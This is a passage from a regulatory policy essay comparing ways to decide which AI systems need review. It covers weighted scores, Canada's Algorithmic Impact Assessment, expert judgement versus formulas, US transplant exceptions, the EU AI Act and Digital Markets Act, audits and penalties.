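Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a weighted count to measure poverty. An analyst first decides whether a person is deprived on each indicator, such as schooling or clean water, then adds up the weights of the deprivations and calls the person poor if the total reaches a cutoff. The UN's global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses ten indicators this way. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight. Living standards has six indicators and the others have two each, so a living standards indicator counts a third as much as one in health or education.

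A regulator could likewise set each topic's weight first and divide it among the topic's criteria, so that adding criteria to a topic would not increase its weight. Suppose a rule has three criteria on automated decisions, one on sensitive data and two on scale, with a cutoff of one third. The table shows the results for three systems under different topic weights.

| Criteria met | Equal topic weights | Half on automated decisions, a quarter on each other topic | Half on sensitive data, a quarter on each other topic |
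|---|---|---|---|
| Two on automated decisions | 0.22: no review | 0.33: review | 0.17: no review |
| Sensitive data only | 0.33: review | 0.25: no review | 0.50: review |
| All three on automated decisions, and sensitive data | 0.67: review | 0.75: review | 0.75: review |

This is a robustness test, which is normal practice with the method. Analysts vary the weights and the cutoff within a reasonable range and check which conclusions stay the same. Here, the last system needs review under all three sets of weights. For the other two, the result depends on value judgements that the regulator should explain.

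Poverty researchers mostly use such tests to check comparisons between countries or regions. A ranking of countries can stay stable while many people move across the cutoff, so a regulator would have to test the results for individual systems.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a weighted score to assess its own automated decision systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as who gets benefits or visas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

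| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Departments complete the questionnaire for every system the directive covers. The score then places the system in one of four levels, and the level determines which further duties apply. The table converts percentages to points by rounding to the nearest whole percentage.

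| Level | Share of points | Points | Outside experts who must review the system | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–43 | None | No |
| II | 26–50% | 44–85 | At least one | No |
| III | 51–75% | 86–127 | At least one | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | 128–169 | At least two | Yes |

The start of Level II therefore works as the cutoff for an outside review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, so the start of Level III also matters.

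Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce risk. A department that earns at least 80% of these points deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points (53%) is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%), which is Level II, so the system can make decisions without a person. A system with between 44 and about 50 risk points can drop to Level I in the same way and avoid outside review.

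Under the EU's DPIA rule, by contrast, planned safeguards don't lower the count. The Canadian deduction sensibly rewards departments for planning safeguards early, but it also lets a department reduce outside scrutiny of those safeguards by promising them.

### One department's points

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that Public Services and Procurement Canada, a federal department, was building to help staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The assistant scored 54 for risk and 38 for mitigation. These figures fit an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 and 46. The mitigation score was just high enough for the deduction, which lowered the risk score to 46 but left the system at Level II.

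Some of the weights are hard to justify as measures of harm. The department got three points because its clients were particularly vulnerable, but four because the system connected to other IT systems. It got another four for using several data sources and four more for taking data from a connected device. The three four-point answers could all follow from the assistant collecting information from other computers, and together they made up 12 of the 54 points. A weighted score can therefore double count, just as a plain count can.

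The mitigation score lets some safeguards compensate for the absence of others. PSPC answered that it had not planned or established a process for people to challenge a decision, but it still qualified for the deduction because it earned enough points for audit trails, consultation and other measures. The directive requires suitable ways to challenge decisions regardless of the score.

The department also rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate", which was worth one more point than "little to no impact". It explained that the assistant would reduce stress and improve job satisfaction. More precise weights could not have prevented the department from adding a point for a benefit.

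### How reliable are the answers?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A system with 88 points would drop from Level III to Level II if its department could not answer one four-point question. Departments that know less about their systems can face fewer duties. By contrast, the Article 29 Working Party recommended carrying out a DPIA when in doubt.

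Many answers also depend on judgement. Under the wording in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate the possible effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They also choose between "reversible" and "likely reversible". Other questions, such as whether the system uses personal information, are easier for an outsider to check.

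There is little independent evidence on how departments answer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the immigration department's assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. Officers make all refusals. The department placed the system at Level II and rated it as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms.

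The researchers compared this with posts by applicants in five Reddit forums. Applicants described waits that had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. One had a job offer that the employer would not hold open, and another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment does not adequately capture the effects of waiting and uncertainty.

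The study shows that people can reasonably dispute the department's answer, but it doesn't show that the score was wrong. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and the software may not have caused the delays. The researchers did not rescore the assessment, and changing one impact rating by a step would probably add only a point or so. One mistaken answer matters less in a long questionnaire than in a count with a cutoff of two, where it often decides the outcome. The greater danger with a long questionnaire is that a department will be slightly too optimistic in many answers.

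Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed Benoit Deshaies, an official who helped oversee the tool. He said that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and he thought that technical staff might lack the background to judge effects on rights. Departments had published 22 assessments by then, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

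Outside experts check a department's answers, but only for systems at Level II and above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to do this first and to stop if they find discrepancies that could change the level. If a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, no outside expert checks its answers. One assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had a risk score of 30, which meant Level I and no outside review.

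Publication partly makes up for this, because journalists and researchers can read the answers, as Das and colleagues did, but can't read an unpublished DPIA count. Sanctions seem to have played little part. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) reported that the Treasury Board Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, though departments had published only five assessments by then.

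### How weights change gaming

Weights can make a trigger harder to escape if criteria that are expensive to remove count for more. In the earlier example, where criteria A, B and C cost 1, 2 and 10 to remove and a review costs 5, the developer escaped a two-criterion rule by removing A and B. If the regulator instead gives A and B one point each and C three, with a cutoff of three, C triggers review by itself. The developer would have to spend 10 removing C to avoid a review that costs 5, so it accepts the review.

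In the invented market of 800 systems from the same section, this weighted rule would trigger review of the same 400 systems as a plain count with a cutoff of one. But the plain count gives the developers of 300 other systems a reason to remove A or B. Under the weighted rule, those developers have no reason to change anything, because A and B together score only two.

The three criteria in that market are equally good signs of risk, so equal weights would be best for prediction. The unequal weights work better only because C is hard to remove. If the regulator gave three points to A and one each to B and C, the developer could fall below the cutoff by removing A at a cost of 1, whereas escaping the plain two-criterion rule costs 3.

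These two aims can conflict. Whether software makes the final decision may be one of the best signs of risk, and so may deserve a high weight. But developers can easily describe the software's role differently, and a high weight gives them more reason to do so.

### Cliffs and cheap points

A weighted score still has cutoffs, and a long questionnaire offers many small ways to get below them. A Canadian department with 87 risk points could reach Level II by lowering two impact ratings by one step each, if each step is worth a point. A single point can matter more at the threshold for the mitigation deduction. A department with 61 of the 77 mitigation points gets no deduction, but with 62, a system that has 90 risk points loses 13.5 of them. That last mitigation point is worth more than any single answer in the pay assistant's assessment, and a department could earn it with little effort. In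 that assessment, a promise to publish the documents on bias testing was worth one point.

None of these sources shows that Canadian departments adjust their answers to reach a lower level. Researchers could check whether published scores cluster just below the boundaries, as banks' scores do, but they would need many more than 22 assessments.

A continuous score can remove the cliffs. The United States still ranks heart transplant patients in tiers, but it now ranks lung transplant patients by a continuous score that combines several factors. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that a continuous score softens the cliffs, because a small change in treatment no longer moves a patient into a much higher tier.

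A continuous score can also distinguish between patients in the same tier. Among the most urgent heart patients who died while waiting, a quarter died within 13 days and another quarter lived for more than 118 days.

But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that hospitals can still manipulate the factors behind a continuous score. Such a score also gives hospitals an incentive to exaggerate for more patients. Under a tier system, a small exaggeration helps only patients near a boundary, but under a continuous score it can move almost any patient ahead of a few others.

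A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by making reviews longer for systems with higher scores. Suppose each point adds 1 to the cost of review, and A and B carry one point each and C carries three. Removing A would cost 1 and save 1, so the developer would gain nothing. Removing B or C would cost more than it saved. A new product description that cost 0.5 and removed one point would still leave the developer 0.5 better off, however high the system's score.

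Some duties cannot vary by degree, however. Canada must either require a person to make the final decision or allow the software to make it, so even a continuous score would need a cutoff for that duty.

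## Would case-by-case judgement do better?

One weakness of both counts and weighted scores is that somebody has to choose the criteria before seeing the products. Under a judgement-based trigger, an official or board looks at the whole product and decides whether it needs a review. Without the Article 29 Working Party's nine criteria, the GDPR would also rely on judgement for any processing not covered by the three examples in Article 35(3) or the national lists, but the organisation itself would decide whether a review was needed.

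### What an assessor can notice

An assessor can look past a product's description. A provider that replaces its score with a "suggested reading order" may satisfy someone who only checks a form, but an assessor who watches a recruiter use the software for ten minutes will see that it ranks applicants. An assessor can also avoid double counting. The furniture shop in the earlier example meets three criteria because it runs one automated credit check. The assessor can count that check once, then consider how much being refused a sofa on credit harms someone.

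Judgement helps most with dangers that no list includes. An app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs might meet only the criterion on innovative technology, because it scores nobody, stores no sensitive data and decides nothing about its users. But a wrong answer could kill someone, and an official who asks whether the app could seriously hurt anyone can spot that danger without a specific criterion for it.

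In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of when judgement should override a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does nearly every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Broken legs are too rare for a formula's designer to include them.

A judgement-based trigger also makes escape harder to plan. In the escape model, the developer removes the cheapest criteria until its product is just below the cutoff. Without a list or a cutoff, the developer has to make the whole product seem safe. It can do that by making the product safer or by spending the money on persuading the assessor.

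### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules versus Standards* that the main difference is timing, because officials work out what a rule requires before anyone acts but work out the details of a standard only when they apply it to a case.

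A rule costs more to write than a broad standard but less to apply. In an invented example, a regulator spends €500,000 to research and write a rule that counts criteria, which then costs €500 per product to apply. A standard costs €50,000 to write and €5,000 in expert time per product to apply. The total costs are equal at 100 products. For ten products, the standard costs €100,000 and the rule €505,000. For 10,000 products, the standard costs about €50 million and the rule €5.5 million.

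This reasoning favours counts for common products, such as hiring software, and judgement for the few most capable AI models. The similarity of the products also matters. If 10,000 products raise the same few questions, the regulator can answer them once in a rule, but if each product is different, much of the work of writing the rule will be wasted.

Kaplow also considered the people who have to obey the law. A standard that is cheap for the regulator can be expensive for them. A firm can apply a clear rule itself, but it may need a lawyer to predict how an official will apply a standard. Some firms will guess instead of paying for that advice.

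Rapid technical change makes rules more work for regulators, who have to rewrite them. Before the 2018 reform of US heart transplants, officials considered ranking patients by a score. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that officials abandoned the idea because a score would take too long to develop and because devices that support failing hearts were changing quickly. AI regulators face the same difficulty with a criterion such as "innovative technology", whose meaning changes every year.

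### Inconsistency, lobbying and delay

Two competent officials can disagree about the same product, and a high rate of agreement can hide how often this happens. For example, two officials might assess the same 100 systems, each call ten of them high-risk, and agree on 90. If each picked ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. Of the 15 systems that at least one official calls high-risk, both call only five high-risk. For the other ten, the result depends on which official gets the file.

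There is little research on how often assessors agree about AI systems. The nearest evidence is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), in which appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The study covers only one organisation's reading of a draft law, so it does not show how often independent assessors would disagree, though they are most likely to disagree about unclear cases like that 40%.

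A count still allows such disagreement, since the small firm in the hiring example had four arguable criteria, but it limits the argument to whether each criterion is met. Under a judgement-based trigger, a firm can argue about anything that might influence the official, including its good intentions and the jobs it provides. Large firms can do this better than small ones because they employ people to deal with regulators.

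Judgement also takes time. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If assessing one product took one person two weeks, 40 people who did nothing else could assess about 900 products a year, which would not cover every hiring tool, chatbot and credit check in the EU. A firm that had to wait for their answer would not learn whether it needed a review until it had paid for much of the design.

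The case for case-by-case judgement is mainly a case for judgement by someone independent of the firm. Leaving the judgement to the firm would remove the queue, but also most of the benefit. If a firm has to answer nine questions, it can answer them all wrongly, but an inspector can check each answer. It can more easily reach the conclusion that saves it money when it only has to form an overall view of its own product. New York City's hiring law has this weakness, because employers decide for themselves how much their software influences a decision.

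### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1940s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did so in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

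The result held for different kinds of task and for both experienced and inexperienced judges. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews. One likely reason the formulas did better is that they give the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person may weigh a fact differently from one day to the next.

Most of these formulas came from data on past outcomes, which AI regulators do not have. But Dawes found that equal weights, which need no such data, also did better than human judges. In the three sets of predictions from the previous section, the average judge's predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.28, 0.33 and 0.19, compared with 0.34, 0.60 and 0.48 for equal weights. People seem better at choosing what to look at than at combining the information. This supports letting experts write the list of criteria and a formula add up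 the answers.

A study of sick children in Tanzania found the opposite. In *Modified systemic inflammatory response syndrome and provider gestalt predicting adverse outcomes*, Nariadhara, Sawe and colleagues (2019) followed 1,350 children under five who came to the emergency department of a large hospital in Dar es Salaam. They compared a children's version of the sepsis rule, which requires at least two of five signs, with the clinicians' first impression of each child as healthy or as mildly, moderately or severely ill.

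| | Two or more signs | Clinician's impression: severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children flagged | 40% | 19% |
| Share of deaths within 24 hours that it caught | 82% | 81% |
| Share of other children correctly not flagged | 61% | 84% |
| Share of all deaths in hospital that it caught | 66% | 70% |
| AUC for deaths within 24 hours | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The clinicians caught almost the same share of early deaths while flagging fewer than half as many children. They also gave an opinion on every child, whereas the researchers could not apply the rule to the 24% who had no white blood cell count. A trigger that counts criteria can fail in the same way when a firm does not know whether it meets one of them.

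The difference is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 37 children died within 24 hours, and the groups differed slightly because the rule's figures exclude children without a blood count. Clinicians may also have saved some children they thought severely ill, which would make correct warnings look like false alarms. Nariadhara and colleagues note that studies elsewhere have reached different conclusions, with some finding clinicians' impressions better than formal rules, some finding them no better, and some finding them inadequate.

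Judgement also has a cutoff, even if nobody writes it down. If the hospital had given urgent attention to the moderately ill children as well, it would have covered 35 of the 37 early deaths, but it would have had to treat 52% of all the children as urgent. A regulator that relies on its officials' judgement still has to tell them how cautious to be.

The Tanzanian result fits with the meta-analysis if the clinicians had better information than the rule used. They could see whether a child was alert, limp or struggling to breathe, and none of the five signs records alertness. An official who tests an AI product may have a similar advantage over a checklist. But an official who reads only the developer's description has just the facts a formula would use, and people tend to combine those less well than a formula does.

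### Exceptions on the heart waiting list

The US heart transplant system supplements fixed criteria with judgement on a large scale. Under the 2018 rules, a hospital can request an exception for a patient who seems as ill as others at one of the top four urgency levels but does not meet that level's criteria. A regional review board then decides.

The 2018 reform was supposed to make exceptions less common, but the share of transplant recipients who held one rose from 10% to 32%, according to Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* that about 30–40% of listings now use exceptions. They found that the boards approved 96.9% of 21,596 applications for patients listed between October 2018 and December 2023.

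Such a high approval rate could mean that hospitals ask only when they have a good case, or that reviewers seldom refuse. The share of patients with an exception request ranged from 0% to 100% across hospitals, with a median of 25%. Some of the extremes may come from hospitals with few patients, and some hospitals specialise in unusual illnesses. Still, a patient's chance of getting an exception probably depends on the hospital as well as the illness.

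If exception patients were as ill as others at the same level, they should die at about the same rate while waiting. Coemans and colleagues tested this with data on 17,116 patients. The table shows how often patients died or became too ill or otherwise unsuitable for a transplant, relative to patients at the lowest level, whose rate is set at 1.

| Level of urgency | Patients who met the standard criteria | Patients with an exception |
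|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At the top two levels, exception patients had a mortality rate about a quarter lower than patients who met the standard criteria. Ahn and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings and call the difference worrying, because it suggests that less urgent patients are getting priority.

Coemans and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar evidence, that exceptions were "roughly appropriately placed". Exception patients at level 1 were less ill than others at that level, but their rate was still three times that of standard patients at level 2, so moving them down would have been a bigger mistake than leaving them there. The same is true of exceptions at level 2.

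At levels 3 and 4, exception patients had a rate more than 50% higher than standard patients. Exception patients at level 4 were slightly closer to standard patients at level 3 than to those at level 4, so the hospitals and boards may have given them too little priority. Hospitals do not seem to be simply exaggerating.

Exceptions also helped patients whose illnesses the criteria fit badly. People with congenital heart disease made up 12% of those who entered level 3 through an exception, but only 1% of those who entered by the standard criteria. Defenders of judgement want exceptions for cases like these, but when a third of patients need one, exceptions are no longer just for rare cases. Coemans and colleagues recommend a more precise measure of risk, based on objective data, so that fewer patients have to ask for an exception.

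The study's data did not show which requests the boards had refused, so some patients counted as exceptions may have received a heart under a request that a board later refused. If those patients were less ill than the rest, the approved exceptions fitted the top levels better than the table suggests.

Patients can receive a heart before the board refuses their exception request. A patient moves to the requested level as soon as the hospital applies, and the application takes a median of three days to reach the board. Ahn and colleagues found that a quarter of the 8,269 patients with exception requests had a transplant before the board received the paperwork. The board later refused the requests of 115 of these patients. Without the exceptions, those 115 hearts could have gone to any of 7,381 other candidates, 117 of whom died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. At most 115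 people missed out on a heart this way, but nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Since May 2019, by contrast, a national board has reviewed non-standard exceptions for liver transplants before they take effect. According to Ahn and colleagues, decisions became faster and approval rates fell significantly, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. This suggests that earlier reviewers had approved some exceptions that patients did not need.

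Whether review comes before or after launch matters for AI too. A provider that uses one of the AI Act's high-risk exemptions decides for itself that the exemption applies, and an authority may check later. If the authority disagrees, it can require changes to the product, but it can't undo decisions the product has already made about people. Review before launch would avoid this, but it would also cause the delay that makes case-by-case judgement unattractive for common products.

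### Criteria without a count in the AI Act

The AI Act uses judgement of this kind for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Providers have extra duties if their models carry "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says this threshold is under review.

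The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computation, the types of input and output, the model's capabilities, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act does not require a model to meet a set number of these criteria. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for an "overall assessment of the criteria" to find models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

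A count would work badly with this list because several criteria overlap. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Because the third figure follows from the first two, a "three of seven" rule could catch a model for its size alone. An official can treat all three as evidence of size and then ask what the model can do and who uses it.

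Officials using judgement could also catch a small model that imitates a larger one and so stays below the threshold, because they can look at its test results and its access to tools.

This flexibility leaves the provider uncertain, because it cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider ask for a reassessment, but only after at least six months have passed since the decision, and only with new, detailed reasons. The Commission can make its decisions easier to predict by specifying and updating the criteria. But in February 2026 it placed work on the systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

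The European Commission does not appear to have announced any designation based on Annex XIII by the start of December 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that pose systemic risk, but the panel's members took up their posts only in June. They were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations and several kinds of risk on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

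This silence is weak evidence about whether the power works. The threshold may already cover every model that worries the Commission, or officials may not yet have looked closely at the models below it. A trigger that depends on someone deciding to act can miss cases because nobody has started looking, whereas a provider whose model passes the computation threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

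### Presumption and rebuttal in the Digital Markets Act

The EU has more experience of combining numbers and judgement under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers". These are large technology companies whose services, such as app stores and search engines, connect businesses with their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

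- it had an annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year;
- it provides the same service in at least three member states;
- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

This test requires a company to meet every condition (k = n), so a company could avoid designation by failing one. To counter this, the law forbids companies from splitting a service to stay below the thresholds. It also lets the European Commission designate a company that misses them, after an investigation.

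The Commission has made both kinds of judgement about Apple's products. Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, but the Commission treated them as one. The iPad's operating system had too few users to meet the thresholds, but the Commission designated it in April 2024 after an investigation of almost eight months. It did so because the system had 11 times the required number of business users and the Commission considered both businesses and consumers locked in.

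Judgement also works in the companies' favour, because a company that meets every threshold can present evidence that its service is, exceptionally, not an important gateway. The Commission accepted this for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser in September 2023, and for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service in February 2024. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The Commission's decisions were more mixed than those of the American heart boards, which approved nearly every request.

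One reason may be that the company has to prove its case to an authority before it escapes the duties. The AI Act copies this approach for general-purpose models. A provider whose model exceeds the computation threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. Under the DPIA rule, by contrast, an organisation whose processing meets two criteria can decide for itself that the processing is not high-risk and record its reasons.

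This procedure is practical under the Digital Markets Act because the Act covers very few companies. The Commission named six gatekeepers in its first round, each large enough to justify months of work by officials and lawyers. A regulator could treat the providers of the most capable AI models the same way, but it could not spend eight months on each of the thousands of firms that use hiring software, and most of those firms could not afford to take part.

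## Which safeguards can be added to a count, and how could they be tested?

A regulator with too many products to judge case by case can keep a count and add safeguards against the ways counts fail. Few of these safeguards have been used for AI long enough to produce evidence, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic and experience in other fields.

### Criteria that require review by themselves

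A system that meets an override criterion must be reviewed whatever its count. The override is meant to catch systems with one serious feature and few others, which a two-criterion rule misses. How well it works depends on which criterion is chosen. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented systems, the criteria were large scale, sensitive data and secret monitoring, and a cutoff of two caught 29 of the 100 high-risk systems. The table shows what the regulator would gain and lose by making one of these three criteria an override.

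| Override | Extra high-risk systems caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per system caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret monitoring | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Sensitive data | 10 | 45 | 4.6 |
| Large scale | 34 | 401 | 12 |

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the overrides for secret monitoring and sensitive data are worthwhile and the one for large scale is not.

False alarms also accumulate as the list of overrides grows. Ten independent overrides that each catch 2% of low-risk systems would together catch 18% of them. Campaign groups can name many features that seem serious enough for an override, so a regulator needs a limit, such as the ratio in the last column.

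An override, like a high weight, resists gaming only if the criterion is hard to remove. In the escape model, an override for A, the easiest criterion to remove, changes nothing because the developer would remove A and B anyway.

### Random audits of systems below the cutoff

Overrides do not help if a developer answers the questions wrongly. A regulator can check the answers by auditing a random selection of the systems that report a count below the cutoff. Let s be what the developer saves by gaming, which is the cost of the review minus the cost of escape. Let a be the chance of an audit and P the penalty if the audit exposes the gaming. Gaming is unprofitable when:

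a × P > s

P covers everything the developer would lose, including the cost of the review it then has to carry out. In the escape model, a developer that spends 3 to avoid a review costing 5 saves 2. If it can escape by rewording a description at a cost of 1, it saves 4.

| Chance of an audit | Penalty must exceed, if gaming saves 2 | Penalty must exceed, if gaming saves 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 400 |
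| 5% | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 |

These figures assume that an audit always exposes gaming. If auditors recognise it only half the time, the penalties must double.

Audits deter firms from avoiding cheap reviews more easily than expensive ones. If a firm saves €10,000 by avoiding a DPIA, a 1% chance of an audit deters it when the penalty is above €1 million, well below the GDPR's €10 million maximum. Complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules costs much more. If a provider saved the €400,000 cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* by avoiding them, deterring it would take a penalty above €40 million at the same audit rate, or above €8 million if the regulator audited 5% of systems. A start-up with only €1 million to lose can't pay either sum, so deterring it would take an audit rate above 40%.

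Audits also cost the regulator money. If developers report counts below the cutoff for 10,000 systems and each audit costs €5,000, auditing 5% of those systems costs €2.5 million. The regulator could concentrate on systems just below the cutoff, but it should still audit some of the others at random, because developers would otherwise learn which patterns lead to audits.

The choice of auditor matters too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may approve them without proper scrutiny. They suggest studying other arrangements, such as payment by insurers or from a regulator-run fund, but found little evidence on how well these work.

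Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits for heart transplants, with a penalty if a board finds that a hospital had no clinical justification for using a device. They cite theoretical work in which a few checks greatly improve incentives, but they did not test the proposal. They caution that a badly designed audit could have unintended consequences. For example, a hospital that feared a penalty might withhold a balloon pump from a patient who needed one.

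### What happened when the US government examined skipped patients

The best recent evidence that scrutiny changes behaviour also comes from transplants. In the United States, organ procurement organisations recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to patients in a ranked order. They can use their own judgement to depart from that order to save an organ that might otherwise go to waste. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that about one in 45 transplanted organs went out of sequence in 2018, compared with nearly one in five in 2024.

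*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* found that, in more than a third of out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, the same donor's other kidney had already gone to a patient in the normal order. Two kidneys from one donor are usually of similar quality, so organ quality probably does not explain all out-of-sequence transplants.

Federal authorities began to examine the practice in 2025. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the rate fell from 20% of allocations in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. That it fell so quickly suggests that many of the earlier departures were avoidable.

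The figures do not show which measure caused the fall. The government launched a public dashboard on 27 August 2025, but the rate had already dropped to 15.2% in June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In 2025 HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, also standardised its data definitions, produced compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and decertified some that failed to meet requirements, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026).

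The organs and the way officials ranked them also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donations from deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade. A new formula for scoring kidneys took effect in October 2024, and He and colleagues found that the out-of-sequence rate for kidneys fell from 20.2% in the year before to 16.8% in the year after. They noticed a turning point after the federal action of August 2025, but could not separate its effect from that of the formula.

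A lower rate is also not necessarily better for patients, because some departures from the order save organs. The share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0% between the two years, which is reassuring, but the data end in October 2025, before the overall rate reached 9%.

This case does not test random audits, because the authorities could monitor every allocation. A procurement organisation enters a code when it bypasses a patient, whereas a firm that decides it does not need a DPIA may leave no record for a regulator to find. The case therefore supports requiring firms to file their answers at least as much as it supports auditing them.

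### Powers to reclassify a system and fine its provider

An audit achieves little if the regulator can't act on the result. Article 80 of the AI Act covers providers that used an exemption in the Act to classify a system as not high-risk. A national authority with "sufficient reason" to disagree must evaluate the system, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 80*, an official summary, adds that providers who fail to comply face fines and provisional measures.

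The Act also provides for fines when a provider misclassifies a system "in order to circumvent" the requirements (myctrl.tools, *Article 80.7*). This wording protects providers that make honest mistakes, but it weakens deterrence because the authority has to prove intent. Suppose the authority audits 5% of systems, recognises half of the misclassified ones and can prove intent in 40% of those. Only 1% of providers that deliberately misclassify a system would pay this fine, so it would have to exceed 100 times what they saved to deter them.

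An order to comply deters much less than a fine, because it mostly makes the provider do what it already should have done. If a provider that is caught only has to pay for the review it avoided, gaming is profitable when the chance of being caught is low. In the escape model, a developer that can spend 3 to avoid a cost of 5 would prefer the review only if its chance of being caught were above 40%.

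Article 80 does not directly cover a provider that says its product has no listed use. An authority that disagrees could use other powers. The European Commission's *Article 83*, for example, requires authorities to act when a provider has failed to register a high-risk system. But the authority must first find the product, which is harder when it is unregistered.

These powers have no track record, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

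### Rules that look through splitting and relabelling

Fines deter false answers, but a developer may still lawfully avoid review by how it divides or describes its product. A look-through rule requires the regulator to classify a product by what it does as a whole, whatever its parts or labels. The Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting a service is one example.

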